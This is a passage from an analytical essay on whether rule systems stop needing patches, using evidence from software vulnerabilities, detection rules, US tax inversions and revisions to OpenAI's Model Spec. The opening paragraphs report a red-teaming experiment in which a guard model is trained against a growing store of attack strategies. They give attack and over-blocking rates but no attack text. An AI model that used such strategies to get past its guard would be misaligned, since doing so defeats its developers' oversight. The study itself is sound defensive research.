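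The extra strategies also seem to have made the guard more likely to block attacks, but no better at detecting them. The guard can respond to an action at five levels, from allowing it to blocking it, and only the top level stops the action. On similar scenarios, the guard trained with the growing store stopped 15 attacks that the other guard let through. In 13 of those, the other guard had asked for verification. When Shang and colleagues counted such requests as blocks, the advantage of the growing store disappeared.

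Over-blocking rose in every trained version, but the final guard still did better on both measures than an agent with the policy in its instructions. That agent let 14.8% of attacks through on similar scenarios and refused 8.8% of legitimate requests. In a small trial with simulated tools from another source, the guard's training cut attack success from 20% to 2% but raised over-blocking by about 13 percentage points. Training in one setting may therefore make a guard too strict in another.

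The number of written rules stayed constant in this experiment because training put all the patches into the guard. The attack success rate fell by more than half. How much effort an attack takes is unknown, because Shang and colleagues tested every guard on the same fixed set of proposed actions, which the attacker could not revise after a block. The store of strategies was still growing during training, and it would take a fresh attack on the final guard to show how many of the 25 strategies still work and how long the next one takes to find.

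## Software vulnerabilities, faulty fixes and detection rules

Experiments with guardrails last days or weeks, but programmers have been patching large programs for decades. They often record when a vulnerability entered the code, when someone reported it and what the fix changed. Attackers exploit these vulnerabilities too, so the records can show whether a long text runs out of vulnerabilities when people keep patching it.

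### Old code and its remaining holes

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for signs that patching uses up a software version's vulnerabilities. If it does, reports about that version should become rarer as it ages. He took vulnerability reports up to 2003 from a public US database and followed four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. He found no clear decline in any of the four. When he grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group declined clearly.

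Rescorla used this result to question whether people should search for vulnerabilities at all. A published fix shows attackers where the hole is, and many users install it late. In his model, publishing reduces harm only if

*p* × (*C*_private + *C*_public) > *C*_public,

where *p* is the chance that attackers would have found the hole anyway, *C*_private is the harm from secret attacks before a fix, and *C*_public is the harm from attacks after it. If public attacks do four times as much harm as secret ones, *p* has to exceed 80%. If there are so many holes that reports never become rarer, *p* must be small. The calculation is much more favorable for a hosted chatbot, because a new rule reaches every user at once and leaves attackers almost no time to exploit the published hole.

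Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), suspected that the database was at fault, since it often listed only the recent versions that a vulnerability affected. Rescorla knew this, but thought the error would exaggerate any decline. Ozment and Schechter used the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security, to trace 140 vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the study period began in 1998. Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. The decline was slow, and half of the 87 took at least 2.6 years to be reported.

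Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were searching. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in Mozilla's software the number of people committing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. More people may have been needed because there were more vulnerabilities to fix, or the extra people may have found more of them. The OpenBSD figures show that fewer vulnerabilities were reported per year, but not that the same effort found fewer.

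### One over testing time

Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, explain why large programs improve slowly even when people fix every bug they find. Suppose a bug causes a failure in a fraction *ε* of random tests. The chance that it survives *t* tests is about e^(−*εt*), so any single bug soon becomes unlikely to survive. But the bugs in a large program cause failures at very different rates. Testing removes the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so each remaining bug takes longer to find.

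Take a program with 60 bugs. Ten of them each cause a failure in one test in 10, ten in one test in 100, and so on up to ten that each cause a failure in one test in a million. If programmers fix each bug when it first appears, the expected results are:

| Tests so far | Bugs left | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43 | 1 test in 21 |
| 1,000 | 33 | 1 test in 213 |
| 10,000 | 23 | 1 test in 2,134 |

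Ten times as much testing cuts the failure rate to a tenth but removes only ten more bugs. More generally, the failure rate after *t* hours of testing is about *k*/*t*, where the constant *k* depends on the program's initial quality and how much of it the tests cover, so halving the rate requires doubling the total testing time. After 1,000 hours, the next halving takes another 1,000 hours, and the one after that takes 2,000.

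The rate can't be much worse than this. Let *N* be the number of bugs left and *E* the failure rate. Each failure leads to a fix, so *N* falls at the rate *E*. The sum *N* + *Et* then changes at the rate −*E* + *E* + *t*(d*E*/d*t*), which equals *t*(d*E*/d*t*). This is negative, because the failure rate falls as bugs disappear. The sum starts at the initial number of bugs, *N*₀, so *Et* can never exceed *N*₀, and *E* can never exceed *N*₀/*t*. Brady and colleagues go on to argue that large programs stay close to a limit of this form over a wide range of *t*, and cite measurements of IBM mainframe software that show the same pattern.

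If this law holds, new exploits become rarer as testing continues, but they still require patches. Each doubling of total testing reveals about as many new bugs as the previous doubling, until the rarest bugs are gone. A specification that gained one clause per exploit would grow slowly, with the logarithm of the testing effort, but would not stop growing early. Learning theory's bound for random cases, 2/(*m* + 1), has the same form as this law.

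OpenBSD fits this picture fairly well. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models on the old vulnerabilities, and only one passed their tests. In that model, the report rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/time, and the expected gap between reports grew from about 20 days to about 42. They also used the model to estimate that people had found 67.6% of the old vulnerabilities. That percentage is somewhat doubtful because the model's expected total grows without limit.

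The law assumes that future use resembles past tests, but attackers have no reason to limit themselves to inputs like those already tested. Brady and colleagues write that a testing team usually improves a program quickly and then reaches diminishing returns, but that a new tester who takes over often finds important bugs quite quickly. The first team's low failure rate applied only to the parts it had tested.

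### New code

A program can run low on bugs if people change it only to fix them, but they usually make other changes to a useful program too. Meir Lehman, a computer scientist, began studying the growth of large programs around 1970 and proposed a set of laws to describe it. Under these laws, a program that people use has to keep changing or it becomes less satisfactory, its functions have to keep growing, and it becomes more complex unless someone works to simplify it.

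In OpenBSD, 61% of the code in the final version was unchanged since 1998. Code added or changed after that introduced the other 53 of the 140 vulnerabilities. The version with the most reported vulnerabilities for its size added software for encrypted connections. Its new code had 33 per million lines, compared with 8.6 in the original code. Features added for protection can introduce vulnerabilities, though this code was not necessarily worse, because security software may attract more people looking for flaws.

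In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added the Firefox browser from 2011. In OpenBSD, the number of known vulnerabilities per line of code fell with almost every release, and Firefox showed a similar pattern. In newly added code, however, the number per line rose and fell without a clear trend, so developers were not reliably writing safer code even as the old code got cleaner.

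The latest releases also look more secure than they are. The median vulnerability lasted 477 days before a patch in OpenBSD and 308 days in Firefox, so many vulnerabilities in recent code had not yet been found. Although Firefox's vulnerabilities had shorter lifetimes, it had about twelve times as many undiscovered vulnerabilities per line as OpenBSD, judging by what people found later.

Similarly, a specification that gains a section for each new product may need fewer and fewer patches to its older sections while the total number of patches stays the same.

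### Fixes that leave the hole open

A fix often doesn't fully close a hole, though each has so far counted as one hole closed. Plexus-utils, a Java library, can unpack archives into a folder the user chooses. If an archive contained a file named "../escape.txt", the library could write that file outside the folder. In 2016, the developers added a check that the file's full path begins with the folder's path. If the folder is /tmp/x/target, this check blocks /tmp/x/escape.txt but allows /tmp/x/target_EVIL/f, which is in a different folder whose name begins with the same characters. The developers closed this hole more than nine years later by requiring a slash after the folder's name.

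Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2PATCH*, use this case to introduce a study of 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs. For 40 of them, they wrote at least one attack that worked both before and after the official fix. They found out what later happened to 23 of these gaps in the fixes. Developers had closed 14, after a median of just over two years, and 9 were still open in August 2026. A real attacker may not be able to reach some of the open gaps, because the study's attacks on them call a library function directly.

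Other counts of faulty fixes are lower. Across open-source projects, about 7% of security fixes have failed to remove the vulnerability completely, and nearly 5% have damaged the software. In 2011, Yin and colleagues checked bug fixes of all kinds in four large operating systems and judged 15% to 24% of them to be wrong. P2Patch's 40% figure is probably higher because the team deliberately attacked each fix, though its sample also contains only vulnerabilities the team could reproduce.

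Real attackers try variants too. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, counted 18 that attackers used in the first half of 2022 before a fix existed. At least nine were variants of vulnerabilities that developers had already patched.

Faulty fixes slow the decline in exploits but don't necessarily stop it. In Brady and colleagues' model, the failure rate still falls in inverse proportion to testing time when 15% of fixes fail, as long as the failed fixes leave old bugs in place and don't keep adding new ones.

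### Attacking every fix again

Iranmanesh and colleagues also use the name P2Patch for their repair system, which runs the patch loop with two AI agents, one that attacks the program and one that patches it. After each patch, the attacker has to find a different way to exploit the same vulnerability. The system adds each successful attack to a permanent list, and the final patch has to block every attack on it. The loop ends when the attacker fails or after four rounds.

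| Round | Programs attacked | New bypass found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 41 (41%) |
| 2 | 41 | 15 (37%) |
| 3 | 15 | 8 (53%) |
| 4 | 8 | 4 (50%) |

In total, 68 of 163 rounds (42%) produced a confirmed bypass. The percentage doesn't fall from round to round, but this is only weak evidence that patching makes no progress. Only programs whose patch had just failed went on to the next round, so later rounds contain the hardest cases. Each program's chance of a bypass could be falling while the average over the remaining programs stays the same. Some bypasses may also be near-copies of earlier ones. The system rejected exact repeats, but nobody checked every attack for real novelty.

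Progress is clearer on the team's held-out attacks. Among attacks that the official fixes had failed to stop, patches blocked 46% on average before any of these rounds, 56% after one round, 59% after two and 62% after three. A fourth round added nothing. As on KernelBench, protection against a fixed set of attacks stopped changing while the loop's own attacker was still finding bypasses. The extra rounds did not lower any program's held-out score, perhaps because the permanent list made it hard for a new patch to reopen an old hole. Iranmanesh and colleagues don't report how much code the patches added.

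A full run cost $2.09 on average and took a median of about 26 minutes. At that price, AI can change the number of vulnerabilities reported each year even if code quality stays the same. Suppose AI agents test the 60-bug program a hundred times as much as people had. They would find about 20 more bugs under the one-over-time law. If they did this within a few weeks, reports would surge and then fall, even though the program would have been improving the whole time. AI agents may also search places that human testers neglected, which would make the surge larger.

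### Removing a whole class of flaw

Some flaws share a cause that developers can remove. OpenBSD and Firefox developers both made many memory-management mistakes, which Shi and colleagues attribute to their use of C and C++. These languages let a program write past the end of the space reserved for a piece of data, and an attacker can use this to take control. Developers can patch each mistake or write in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which rules out such mistakes by default.

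Google took the second approach on Android. It left most of the old code alone and wrote more and more of the new code in memory-safe languages. Memory errors accounted for 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, and their number also fell. The old code had fewer undiscovered errors each year, as in OpenBSD, and the new code added few.

Using a memory-safe language does not prevent flaws unrelated to memory, such as a program putting a file in the wrong folder. Plexus-utils and 60 of the 101 programs in the P2Patch study are written in Java, which is memory-safe.

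For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is to take away the ability that exploits rely on. A shop's agent with no means of issuing refunds can't be talked into giving one, however the customer phrases the request. The shop then needs another way to handle customers who deserve a refund, so this works best for abilities the agent rarely needs.

### Detection rules as specifications

Most vulnerabilities have a clear right answer. For example, an archive should not write files outside its folder. Behavioral specifications, however, often have to balance two kinds of error, as do the rules that security teams use to detect attacks. Company computers record events such as a program starting or a user gaining new rights, and a detection rule describes a pattern of events that should raise an alert. If the rule is too narrow, attackers get past it, and if it is too broad, staff get too many false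 alarms.

*Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) covers the full histories, up to April 2026, of 6,859 rules from Sigma, a community project, and from a collection maintained by the software company Splunk. It is the closest published test of whether detection rules converge under repeated revision.

Comparing the text of successive versions would have been misleading, because people reorder conditions, rename files and change the layout without changing what a rule detects. Long and Evans compared the logic instead:

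1. They translated the Sigma rules into Splunk's search language.
2. They kept only the conditions that decide which events match, and dropped steps that format or summarize the results.
3. They arranged these conditions in a tree, joined by AND, OR and NOT, and put them in a standard order.
4. They matched the parts that two successive trees share and classified the remaining differences as additions, removals or changes.

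Two versions with the same tree always match the same events, but the same logic can also produce different trees, depending on how it is written. The method therefore counts some rewording as a change, and many of the largest edits it found just turned a long chain of alternatives into a list. Even so, only 9% of the 146,566 revisions changed the tree, so counting every revision would have made the rules look far less stable than they were.

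| | Sigma | Splunk |
|---|---|---|
| Rules studied | 4,204 | 2,655 |
| Rules with at least one change in logic | 56% | 56% |
| Of these, rules that both gained and lost conditions | 57% | 56% |
| Of these, rules with an exact reversal of an edit | 9% | 25% |
| Rules observed for at least three years with a change after more than two | 30% | 32% |

Late changes were common, but they don't always show that the earlier wording was wrong. One Splunk rule was meant to detect attackers who use PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, to move between computers. Its logic stayed the same for ten quarters, until the maintainers added an exception for a program that companies use to install software, because the program was setting off false alarms. Other late edits only made a rule more compact.

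The exact reversals are weaker evidence of instability than they seem. In these cases, maintainers changed a rule's structure and then restored the old one in the next version. They made 45% of the reversals in Sigma and 22% of those in Splunk's collection within a day of the original edit, and many of these quick reversals probably corrected simple mistakes. One Splunk rule about access keys had nine reversals, although it was meant to detect the same thing throughout. In two, its maintainers were unsure of a field's name, in six they switched between two ways of writing the same condition, and the last looks like a typing error.

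### Wider coverage or fewer false alarms

To find out why people changed the rules, Long and Evans gave GPT-5 each pair of successive versions. The model labeled each change as an attempt to widen coverage, reduce false alarms, or do both, or as unclear. Attempts to widen coverage were the most common, at 41% of changes in Sigma and 36% in Splunk's collection.

Of the rules with changes in logic, 30% in Sigma and 26% in Splunk's collection had at least one change in each direction. Long and Evans therefore say that roughly a quarter to a third of rules alternate between the two aims, but the share falls to about 16% of all 6,859 rules when those whose logic never changed are included. More than half of the rules that alternated switched direction only once. A rule that starts too narrow, becomes too broad and then gets an exception may well be settling down. The 503 rules that switched direction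 at least twice, about 7% of the total, are stronger evidence of alternation. By the study's count, 319 of them were still switching when it ended.

The labels are also inferences about motive from text alone. Long and Evans checked the labels against the model's own judgment of whether a rule had become broader or narrower, and checked the model's account of what had changed against their trees. Agreement was good on most measures. But they didn't systematically compare the labels with the reasons the maintainers had given. In December 2021, the maintainers of a rule for detecting Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords, added about 181 conditions. Two weeks later they removed about 153, citing the "massive performance impact" of the longer list. Someone who saw only the two versions could not have known this. The study is therefore more reliable on whether rules became broader or narrower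 than on why.

Two of its cases show different ways a rule can fail to settle. One Splunk rule detects new administrator accounts by looking for two events, the creation of an account and its addition to the administrators. A loose version raises an alert if either event occurs, while a strict version requires both. The maintainers went from loose to strict and back to loose in three successive versions, then tried a combination about 13 months later. Long and Evans suggest splitting the rule in two, each with its own alert queue. More patches would not have helped, because the maintainers had not decided how many false alarms were acceptable.

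Maintainers repeatedly changed one Sigma rule without any such indecision. The rule detects well-known system programs that attackers have renamed to disguise them. Whenever the maintainers added a program to the watch list, they also had to add an exception for the program under its normal name. Almost every edit therefore made the rule broader in one way and narrower in another, and both lists kept growing.

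Long and Evans conclude that the histories reflect "ongoing operational trade-offs rather than steady convergence". That is fair for the rules that kept switching, but most rules changed too little to test it. The logic of 44% of the rules never changed, and the median for the rest was two changes. The unchanged rules may have been right from the start, or nobody may have been looking at them. In Sigma, changes in logic peaked around 2022 and then declined sharply, which could mean that the rules had matured or that volunteers had less time. We can't tell which explanation is right in either case, because the histories don't record how many attacks the rules missed or how many false alarms they raised.

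Detection rules give some evidence about length. Maintainers added conditions to existing rules about as often as they removed them. In Sigma, 23.5% of changes in logic added a condition that events had to meet, and 24.6% removed one. In Splunk's collection, the figures were 33.8% and 32.9%. The collections still grew, because maintainers kept writing new rules and had retired only 628 of the 6,859 rules by April 2026.

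## Tax law and organizational rulebooks

Tax law has been growing for much longer than the collections of detection rules, and its opponents are better paid. Companies hire lawyers to find arrangements that obey the wording of the law but avoid the tax, and governments then change the wording.

### The length of the tax code

The US Internal Revenue Code grew from 409,000 words in 1955 to 2.4 million in 2015, or about 3% a year. The Treasury Department also issues regulations on how to apply the code, and the two together had more than 10 million words in 2015. These figures come from the Tax Foundation's *Federal Tax Laws and Regulations Are Now Over 10 Million Words Long* (2015), which uses a legal publisher's counts up to 2005 and the foundation's own for 2015. A simple word count of the 2015 files gave 3.8 million words for the code and 14.7 million for the regulations, but the foundation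 reduced both numbers to account for tables of contents, appendices and similar material.

The National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers within the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has published higher figures for the code alone. PolitiFact's *Tax code so long nobody's really sure its length* cites an Advocate's report that put the code at 1.395 million words in 2001 and 3.7 million in 2008. A change in counting method explains this increase far better than seven years of legislation. The National Taxpayers Union's *A Complex Problem* quotes the Advocate's count for 2012, which was 3,951,104 words. That is more than the Tax Foundation's raw count three years later, so even simple counts evidently depend on the file and the software. The Tax Foundation's series is the better guide to growth because the foundation at least tries to count the same thing throughout.

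For Germany, the best comparable series covers all federal law, not just tax. *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (2020) finds that the federal statutes of both the US and Germany were more than 1.5 times as long in 2018 as in 1994. *Measuring Law Over Time* (Coupette et al., 2021) adds regulations and covers 1998 to 2019. Growth came mainly from regulations in the US and from statutes in Germany. The number of sections and other structural units in German law also fell slightly at times between 2005 and 2010.

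This body of law grew by half in 24 years, or about 1.7% a year. Most of it has nothing to do with tax, so law can grow at that rate without any tax planners. The US tax code grew faster, at 3% a year, but over a different period, and the gap between the two rates doesn't measure the effect of tax avoidance.

### Loopholes, reliefs and drafting style

Congress lengthens the tax code to close loopholes, but also to grant tax breaks and run programs. According to an IRS (2005) summary, the National Taxpayer Advocate named complexity as taxpayers' most serious problem. The main examples were the alternative minimum tax, a credit for low-wage workers, and incentives to save for education and retirement. The credit and the savings incentives are programs. The alternative minimum tax is closer to a patch, because Congress introduced it to stop people with high incomes from combining so many tax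 breaks that they owed almost nothing. Tax breaks can therefore lead to patches, and both lengthen the code.

Cauble (2019) explains in *Simplicity in Tax Law* that Congress often refers to another section and lists modifications to it instead of repeating the language. This saves words but makes the text harder to read. Congress can also leave the details to Treasury, so a shorter statute may just mean longer regulations. In *UStaxWords*, a dataset based on the Tax Foundation's series, Graves calculates that there have been roughly three words of regulation for every word of the code.

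These counts don't record the reason for each addition, so they don't show how much of the growth came from closing loopholes. That would require classifying the amendments one by one, as Long and Evans did with changes to detection rules. The categories would also interact, because complexity makes avoidance easier, as the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The Complexity of the Tax Code* points out.

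### Corporate inversions

Corporate inversion is a loophole with a record clear enough to follow patch by patch. In an inversion, a US company arranges for a foreign company to become its legal parent, often without moving its headquarters. Before 2018, the US taxed companies with an American parent on their worldwide profits, although it usually didn't tax foreign profits until the companies brought them home. It generally taxed companies with a foreign parent only on their US profits.

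The first known inversion came in 1983, when McDermott, an engineering company, moved its tax home from Texas to Panama by placing itself under one of its own foreign subsidiaries. Congress then taxed that kind of deal, so in 1994 another Texas company, Helen of Troy, placed itself under a newly created company in Bermuda. The Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of Corporate Inversions* (2017) identifies 60 completed inversions up to 2015, and most of the numbers below come from that list.

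| Patch | Next route | Completed deals |
|---|---|---|
| 1994: shareholders owe tax on their gains when a company inverts | Invert anyway and let the shareholders pay | 6 in 1999, 3 in 2001 |
| 2004: the new parent counts as American if the old shareholders own at least 80% of it, with lighter penalties from 60% | Move to a country where the company already does substantial business, or merge with a smaller foreign company | 10 from 2004 to 2011 |
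| 2009 and 2012: Treasury tightens the test of substantial business | Mergers | 7 in 2012, 4 in 2014 |
| September 2014: Treasury blocks several ways of getting below 80% | Mergers that leave the old shareholders with less than 60% | 7 in 2015 |
| November 2015 and April 2016: Treasury restricts the choice of country and stops counting some of the foreign partner's size | Mergers in which each side owns about half | At least 6 in 2016 |
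| December 2017: Congress cuts the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% | None on a large scale | No major ones |

The IRS announced the 1994 patch only about three months after Helen of Troy called a meeting to approve its plan, according to Paul in *Has Helen's Ship Sailed*. But the patch penalized shareholders, while the planning and much of the benefit were at company level, a mismatch that the tax scholar Shaviro (2019) also describes. Hicks and James (2014), in *Select Corporate Migration and Combination Considerations in an Ever Changing Environment*, add that many shareholders were tax-exempt institutions and that others had little gain to tax because share prices had fallen. The patch also weakened over time as taxable accounts held a smaller share of US corporate stock. Levine (2022), in *The U.S. Anti-Inversion Regime*, cites an estimate that this share fell from 84% in 1965 to 24%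 in 2015.

The 2004 statute moved the penalty to the company. If the old shareholders kept 80% or more of the new parent, the US still taxed it as an American company. If they kept between 60% and 80%, then for ten years the company could not use losses or credits to offset gains from moving assets abroad. Below 60%, the statute did not apply. The statute ended moves to a shell company in Bermuda, but it exempted any company with "substantial business activities" in its new home and left Treasury to define the term.

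Treasury changed that definition twice. At first, a company could be sure of qualifying if it had 10% of its staff, assets and sales in the new country. Treasury withdrew that threshold in 2009 and left only a general test of the facts, which Ensco, Aon and Rowan met when they moved to Britain. In 2012 it began requiring 25%, which few multinationals could reach. Marples and Gravelle (2021), in *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers*, write that this effectively closed the route, although they report that in 2016 Cardtronics announced a plan to use it.

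Most companies turned to mergers. When the American manufacturer Eaton bought Cooper, an Irish company, and moved its legal home to Ireland, Eaton's shareholders expected to own 73% of the combined company. In the first nine months of 2014, ten companies announced that they were considering inversions. Their combined assets exceeded those of all 48 companies that had inverted in the previous two decades, mostly because the ten included the drug company Pfizer.

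Treasury's September 2014 notice stopped companies from using cash to inflate the foreign partner's size, or unusually large dividends to shrink the American partner before the merger. Six of the ten companies called off their inversions, though not always because of the notice. Pfizer, for example, failed to reach an agreement with AstraZeneca. Foreign companies then bought three of the six. These purchases had a similar tax effect and are a fair example of the nearest unblocked strategy. Companies proposed at least 14 more inversions by January 2017 and completed at least 11 by the end of 2016.

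Pfizer tried again with Allergan, an Irish company, in a merger that would have left Pfizer's shareholders with 56% of the combined company, below the 60% threshold. Allergan owed part of its size to buying American companies. In April 2016, Treasury stopped counting stock that a foreign company had issued to buy American companies in the previous three years. By one estimate, this raised the figure for Pfizer's shareholders to about 70%, and Pfizer withdrew two days after the change.

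### Patches or incentives

The timing suggests that the patches slowed inversions. Marples and Gravelle report that foreign acquisitions of US businesses fell by 15% in 2016 and 32% in 2017, before the lower tax rate took effect. Acquisitions from Ireland, a popular destination for inverting companies, fell from $176 billion in 2015 to $7 billion in 2017. They conclude that the 2016 rules had probably already discouraged most tax-motivated inversions. Shearman & Sterling's *Final Regulations on Inversions* (2018) also attributes the slowdown to Treasury's notices and regulations.

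But part of the fall may have come from companies waiting in 2017 because they expected a lower tax rate. Pfizer's chief executive said that deals were generally on hold while Congress considered tax reform. The acquisition figures also include ordinary takeovers, not just inversions.

Evidence from after the 2017 tax act favors the explanation based on incentives. The American Action Forum's *Recalling Inversions* finds that no major inversion has been completed since the act and that at least one has been reversed. An advocacy newsletter, *A Competitive U.S. Tax System Supports Business Investment in America* (2025), counts 27 major inversions in the five years before the act and none after it. Lyon (2020), in *Insights on Trends in U.S. Cross-Border M&A Transactions*, found that the pattern of mergers in 2018 and 2019 was consistent with the act having made the US a more attractive tax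 home.

The act combined the rate cut with patches, so it doesn't clearly show what the cut did by itself. It taxed companies' accumulated foreign earnings at 8% or 15.5%, but a company that inverted within the next ten years would owe 35%. Marples and Gravelle doubt that a lower rate alone could have ended inversions, since it would have to match the lowest rate abroad, which might be zero. Even after the cut, the U.S. rate was higher than Ireland's 12.5%.

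The most plausible explanation is that the patches made inverting more expensive and the 2017 act then reduced its benefit. Treasury's rules account for much of the slowdown in 2016. But companies had found another route within a few years of every earlier patch, and the sources record no comparable new wave after 2017. A rule writer who tracked only the number of exploits might have credited the last patch with the whole result.

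The inversion rules did not get shorter when the deals stopped. Treasury finalized its 2016 rules in July 2018, after the rate cut. Levine writes that incentives to invert "appear to be at a low ebb" and questions whether the rules still justify their complexity.

### General anti-avoidance rules

A legislature can try to block avoidance in general instead of one route at a time. A general anti-avoidance rule lets the authorities disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid tax, even if it satisfies every specific rule. Canada has had one since 1988 and Britain since 2013.

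US courts developed something similar, the economic substance doctrine, which goes back to the 1935 Supreme Court case *Gregory v. Helvering*. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares. If the company had passed them to her directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she created a second company, moved the shares into it, closed it within days and took the shares, claiming that this was a tax-free corporate reorganization. Every step followed the statute, but the court ruled that an operation with no business purpose was not the kind of reorganization Congress had meant.

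Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it, in both cases apart from federal income tax effects. Failing either test brings a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the relevant facts.

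David Weisbach argues for general anti-abuse rules in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). A simple rule handles common transactions well and some rare ones badly. In most areas of law the rare mistakes do little harm, but taxpayers can choose their transactions, so a rare transaction that escapes tax soon becomes common. Drafters then have to write detailed provisions for transactions that would otherwise hardly exist. If a general anti-abuse rule covers those transactions, the specific rules can stay simple.

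Critics object that a general rule creates uncertainty. A company with an honest but unusual plan can't be sure that officials will accept its purpose, so it may pay for more advice or give up the plan, which is a form of over-blocking. Weisbach answers that uncertainty is useful when it deters tax planning, because planning uses up skilled work and produces nothing of value to society. That answer is much weaker for the company with the honest plan. Britain limits the problem by making tax officials consult an independent panel before they apply its general rule.

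Specific rules can be uncertain too, including the 80% threshold, which looks like a bright line. In a dispute over that threshold, the IRS told Delphi Automotive, a car parts maker, in 2014 that one of its businesses had been an American company since a 2009 transaction. According to Levine, the company waited nearly two years before the IRS's appeals office decided that no adjustment was necessary.

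Treasury's changes to the business-activity test provide a little evidence about deterrence. Between 2009 and 2012, the test had no fixed percentage, so companies had to rely on a general judgment of the facts, and several moved abroad anyway. The fixed 25% threshold that followed deterred far more of them, but it was also much stricter, so the comparison doesn't show that precise rules deter better than vague ones.

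### Whether general rules kept the law short

The inversion statute is a more direct test of Weisbach's argument, because it has contained an anti-avoidance clause since 2004. The clause disregards any transfer of property that is part of a plan with a principal purpose of avoiding the statute. This was apparently not enough, because Levine writes that Treasury's regulations grew in under two years into a "12-section behemoth".

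One likely reason is that the clause couldn't reach many of the deals. Congress had set thresholds of 60% and 80%, so a company whose shareholders kept 56% could argue that it was following the statute, not avoiding it. The economic substance doctrine also fit poorly, because a merger does combine two businesses and companies could usually name non-tax reasons for it. The annual number of inversions peaked in 2012, two years after Congress put the doctrine into the tax code.

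The wider record supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. American courts could already disregard sham transactions in 1955, when the Tax Foundation's series begins, and the tax code still grew almost sixfold. Germany had a general rule against tax abuse throughout the years in which its federal statutes grew by more than half, though that figure covers all federal statutes, not just tax law. General rules evidently didn't stop either body of law from growing. They may have slowed the growth, but nobody knows how long the law would have become without them.

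A legislature can also add a general rule without removing the specific ones, as Congress did in 2010. Weisbach argues that a general rule lets drafters keep the other rules simple, but it can't shorten the law if they go on writing as before. Consolidating a behavioral specification likewise requires someone to delete the old clauses.

### University rules

Rulebooks can grow more slowly as they get longer. In *Limits to Bureaucratic Growth* (1998), Martin Schulz found that the more written rules a large American university had, the more slowly it created new ones. This contradicts the theory that rules breed more rules because each one needs others to explain and enforce it. *The Dynamics of Rules* (2000), by James March, Schulz and Xueguang Zhou, follows Stanford University's rules over most of a century and supports the same pattern.

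One explanation for the slowdown in new rules is that each rule leaves fewer problems that could prompt another. Once a university has a rule on late grades, for example, a late grade no longer calls for a new decision. Common problems get rules first, much as testing removes a program's most frequent bugs first, and the rest come up less often. Administrators may also have had less time to write new rules because they had more old ones to maintain.

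Slower rule creation doesn't establish convergence in length, because new rules kept appearing and the count excludes any paragraphs that administrators added to existing rules. The slowdown does contradict the idea that every rulebook must grow faster as it gets longer.

The university also had no equivalent of a tax adviser. Students and staff sometimes exploit a rule, but few make a living from it, and late grades aren't usually attempts to evade the policy on them. If that difference matters, the parts of an AI specification that settle ordinary questions should stabilize sooner than the parts that people attack. Comparing one university with one tax code can't establish this, because they differ in many other ways.

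### Where the comparison with AI rules fails

Tax law is in some ways a harder case than an AI specification, because those who want to avoid the rules can influence them. An AI developer faces pressure from customers who dislike refusals, but it doesn't have to negotiate its rules with people who write jailbreaks. Companies and their lobbyists took part in the debate before the 2004 tax statute. The Senate wanted the lighter penalties to start just above 50%, but the law adopted the House of Representatives' figure of 60%. Pfizer's later figure of 56% fell between the two. From 2014 onward, successive budget proposals and bills would have replaced the thresholds with a single 50% cut-off, usually with a further test of where managers run the company, but Congress had passed none of them by June 2021.

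Legislation is also slow. Ten years passed between the 1994 patch and the statute that replaced its approach, while a developer can rewrite a chatbot's instructions in an afternoon. When a loophole stays open for years, advisers have time to study it and sell it to more clients, so tax loopholes probably get more use than exploits in a hosted AI system would.

Courts can remove a patch as well. In 2017 a federal court in Texas set aside the 2016 rule that had stopped Pfizer, because Treasury had put it into force without first inviting public comment. The final version in 2018 fixed this problem. A chatbot's user has no comparable right of appeal, and the developer can decide what its own rules mean. This makes general rules easier to use in a specification than in tax law, but a user whose honest request is blocked has little recourse.

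Tax avoidance and attacks on chatbots differ most in the money at stake. Companies that inverted cut their worldwide tax by an average of $45 million in the first year, according to the Congressional Budget Office, and Marples and Gravelle put the possible loss of revenue from Pfizer alone at up to $1.4 billion a year. Few people who attack a chatbot could justify spending on that scale, but they can make many more attempts because each one costs almost nothing. American companies completed 60 inversions in 33 years, while attackers sent 695,000 queries to the first version of Anthropic's classifiers. A model in training can also try an exploit thousands of times.

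## How published specifications for AI models have changed

AI developers revise their rules for models much faster than legislatures revise tax law, and some publish the changes. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presented the first draft of the company's specification in May 2024. OpenAI had revised the specification at least six times by August 2026, and it keeps old versions online, so anyone can compare the wording.

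The Model Spec ranks instructions by who gave them, an order OpenAI calls the chain of command. OpenAI's hard rules come first, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, then those from users. Most of the other rules are defaults that a developer or user can change.

| Release | Main additions | Removed or replaced | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First draft | Nothing | To invite public discussion of how models should behave |
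| February 2025 | Many more rules; a commitment to intellectual freedom; a section meant to cover every reason for refusing | Rules that stood outside the chain of command | Feedback, research and experience with users |
| April 2025 | "Misalignment" as a cause of wrong goals | Nothing of substance | A correction |
| September 2025 | Principles for agents; a new top level of authority; a commitment not to optimize answers for revenue | The old top level; the old style of refusal | Models doing more than chat; public input |
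| October 2025 | Guidance on delusions and mania; a section on users' ties to other people | A requirement for explicit permission before a model follows a tool's output | Users' well-being; clearer handling of complex instructions |
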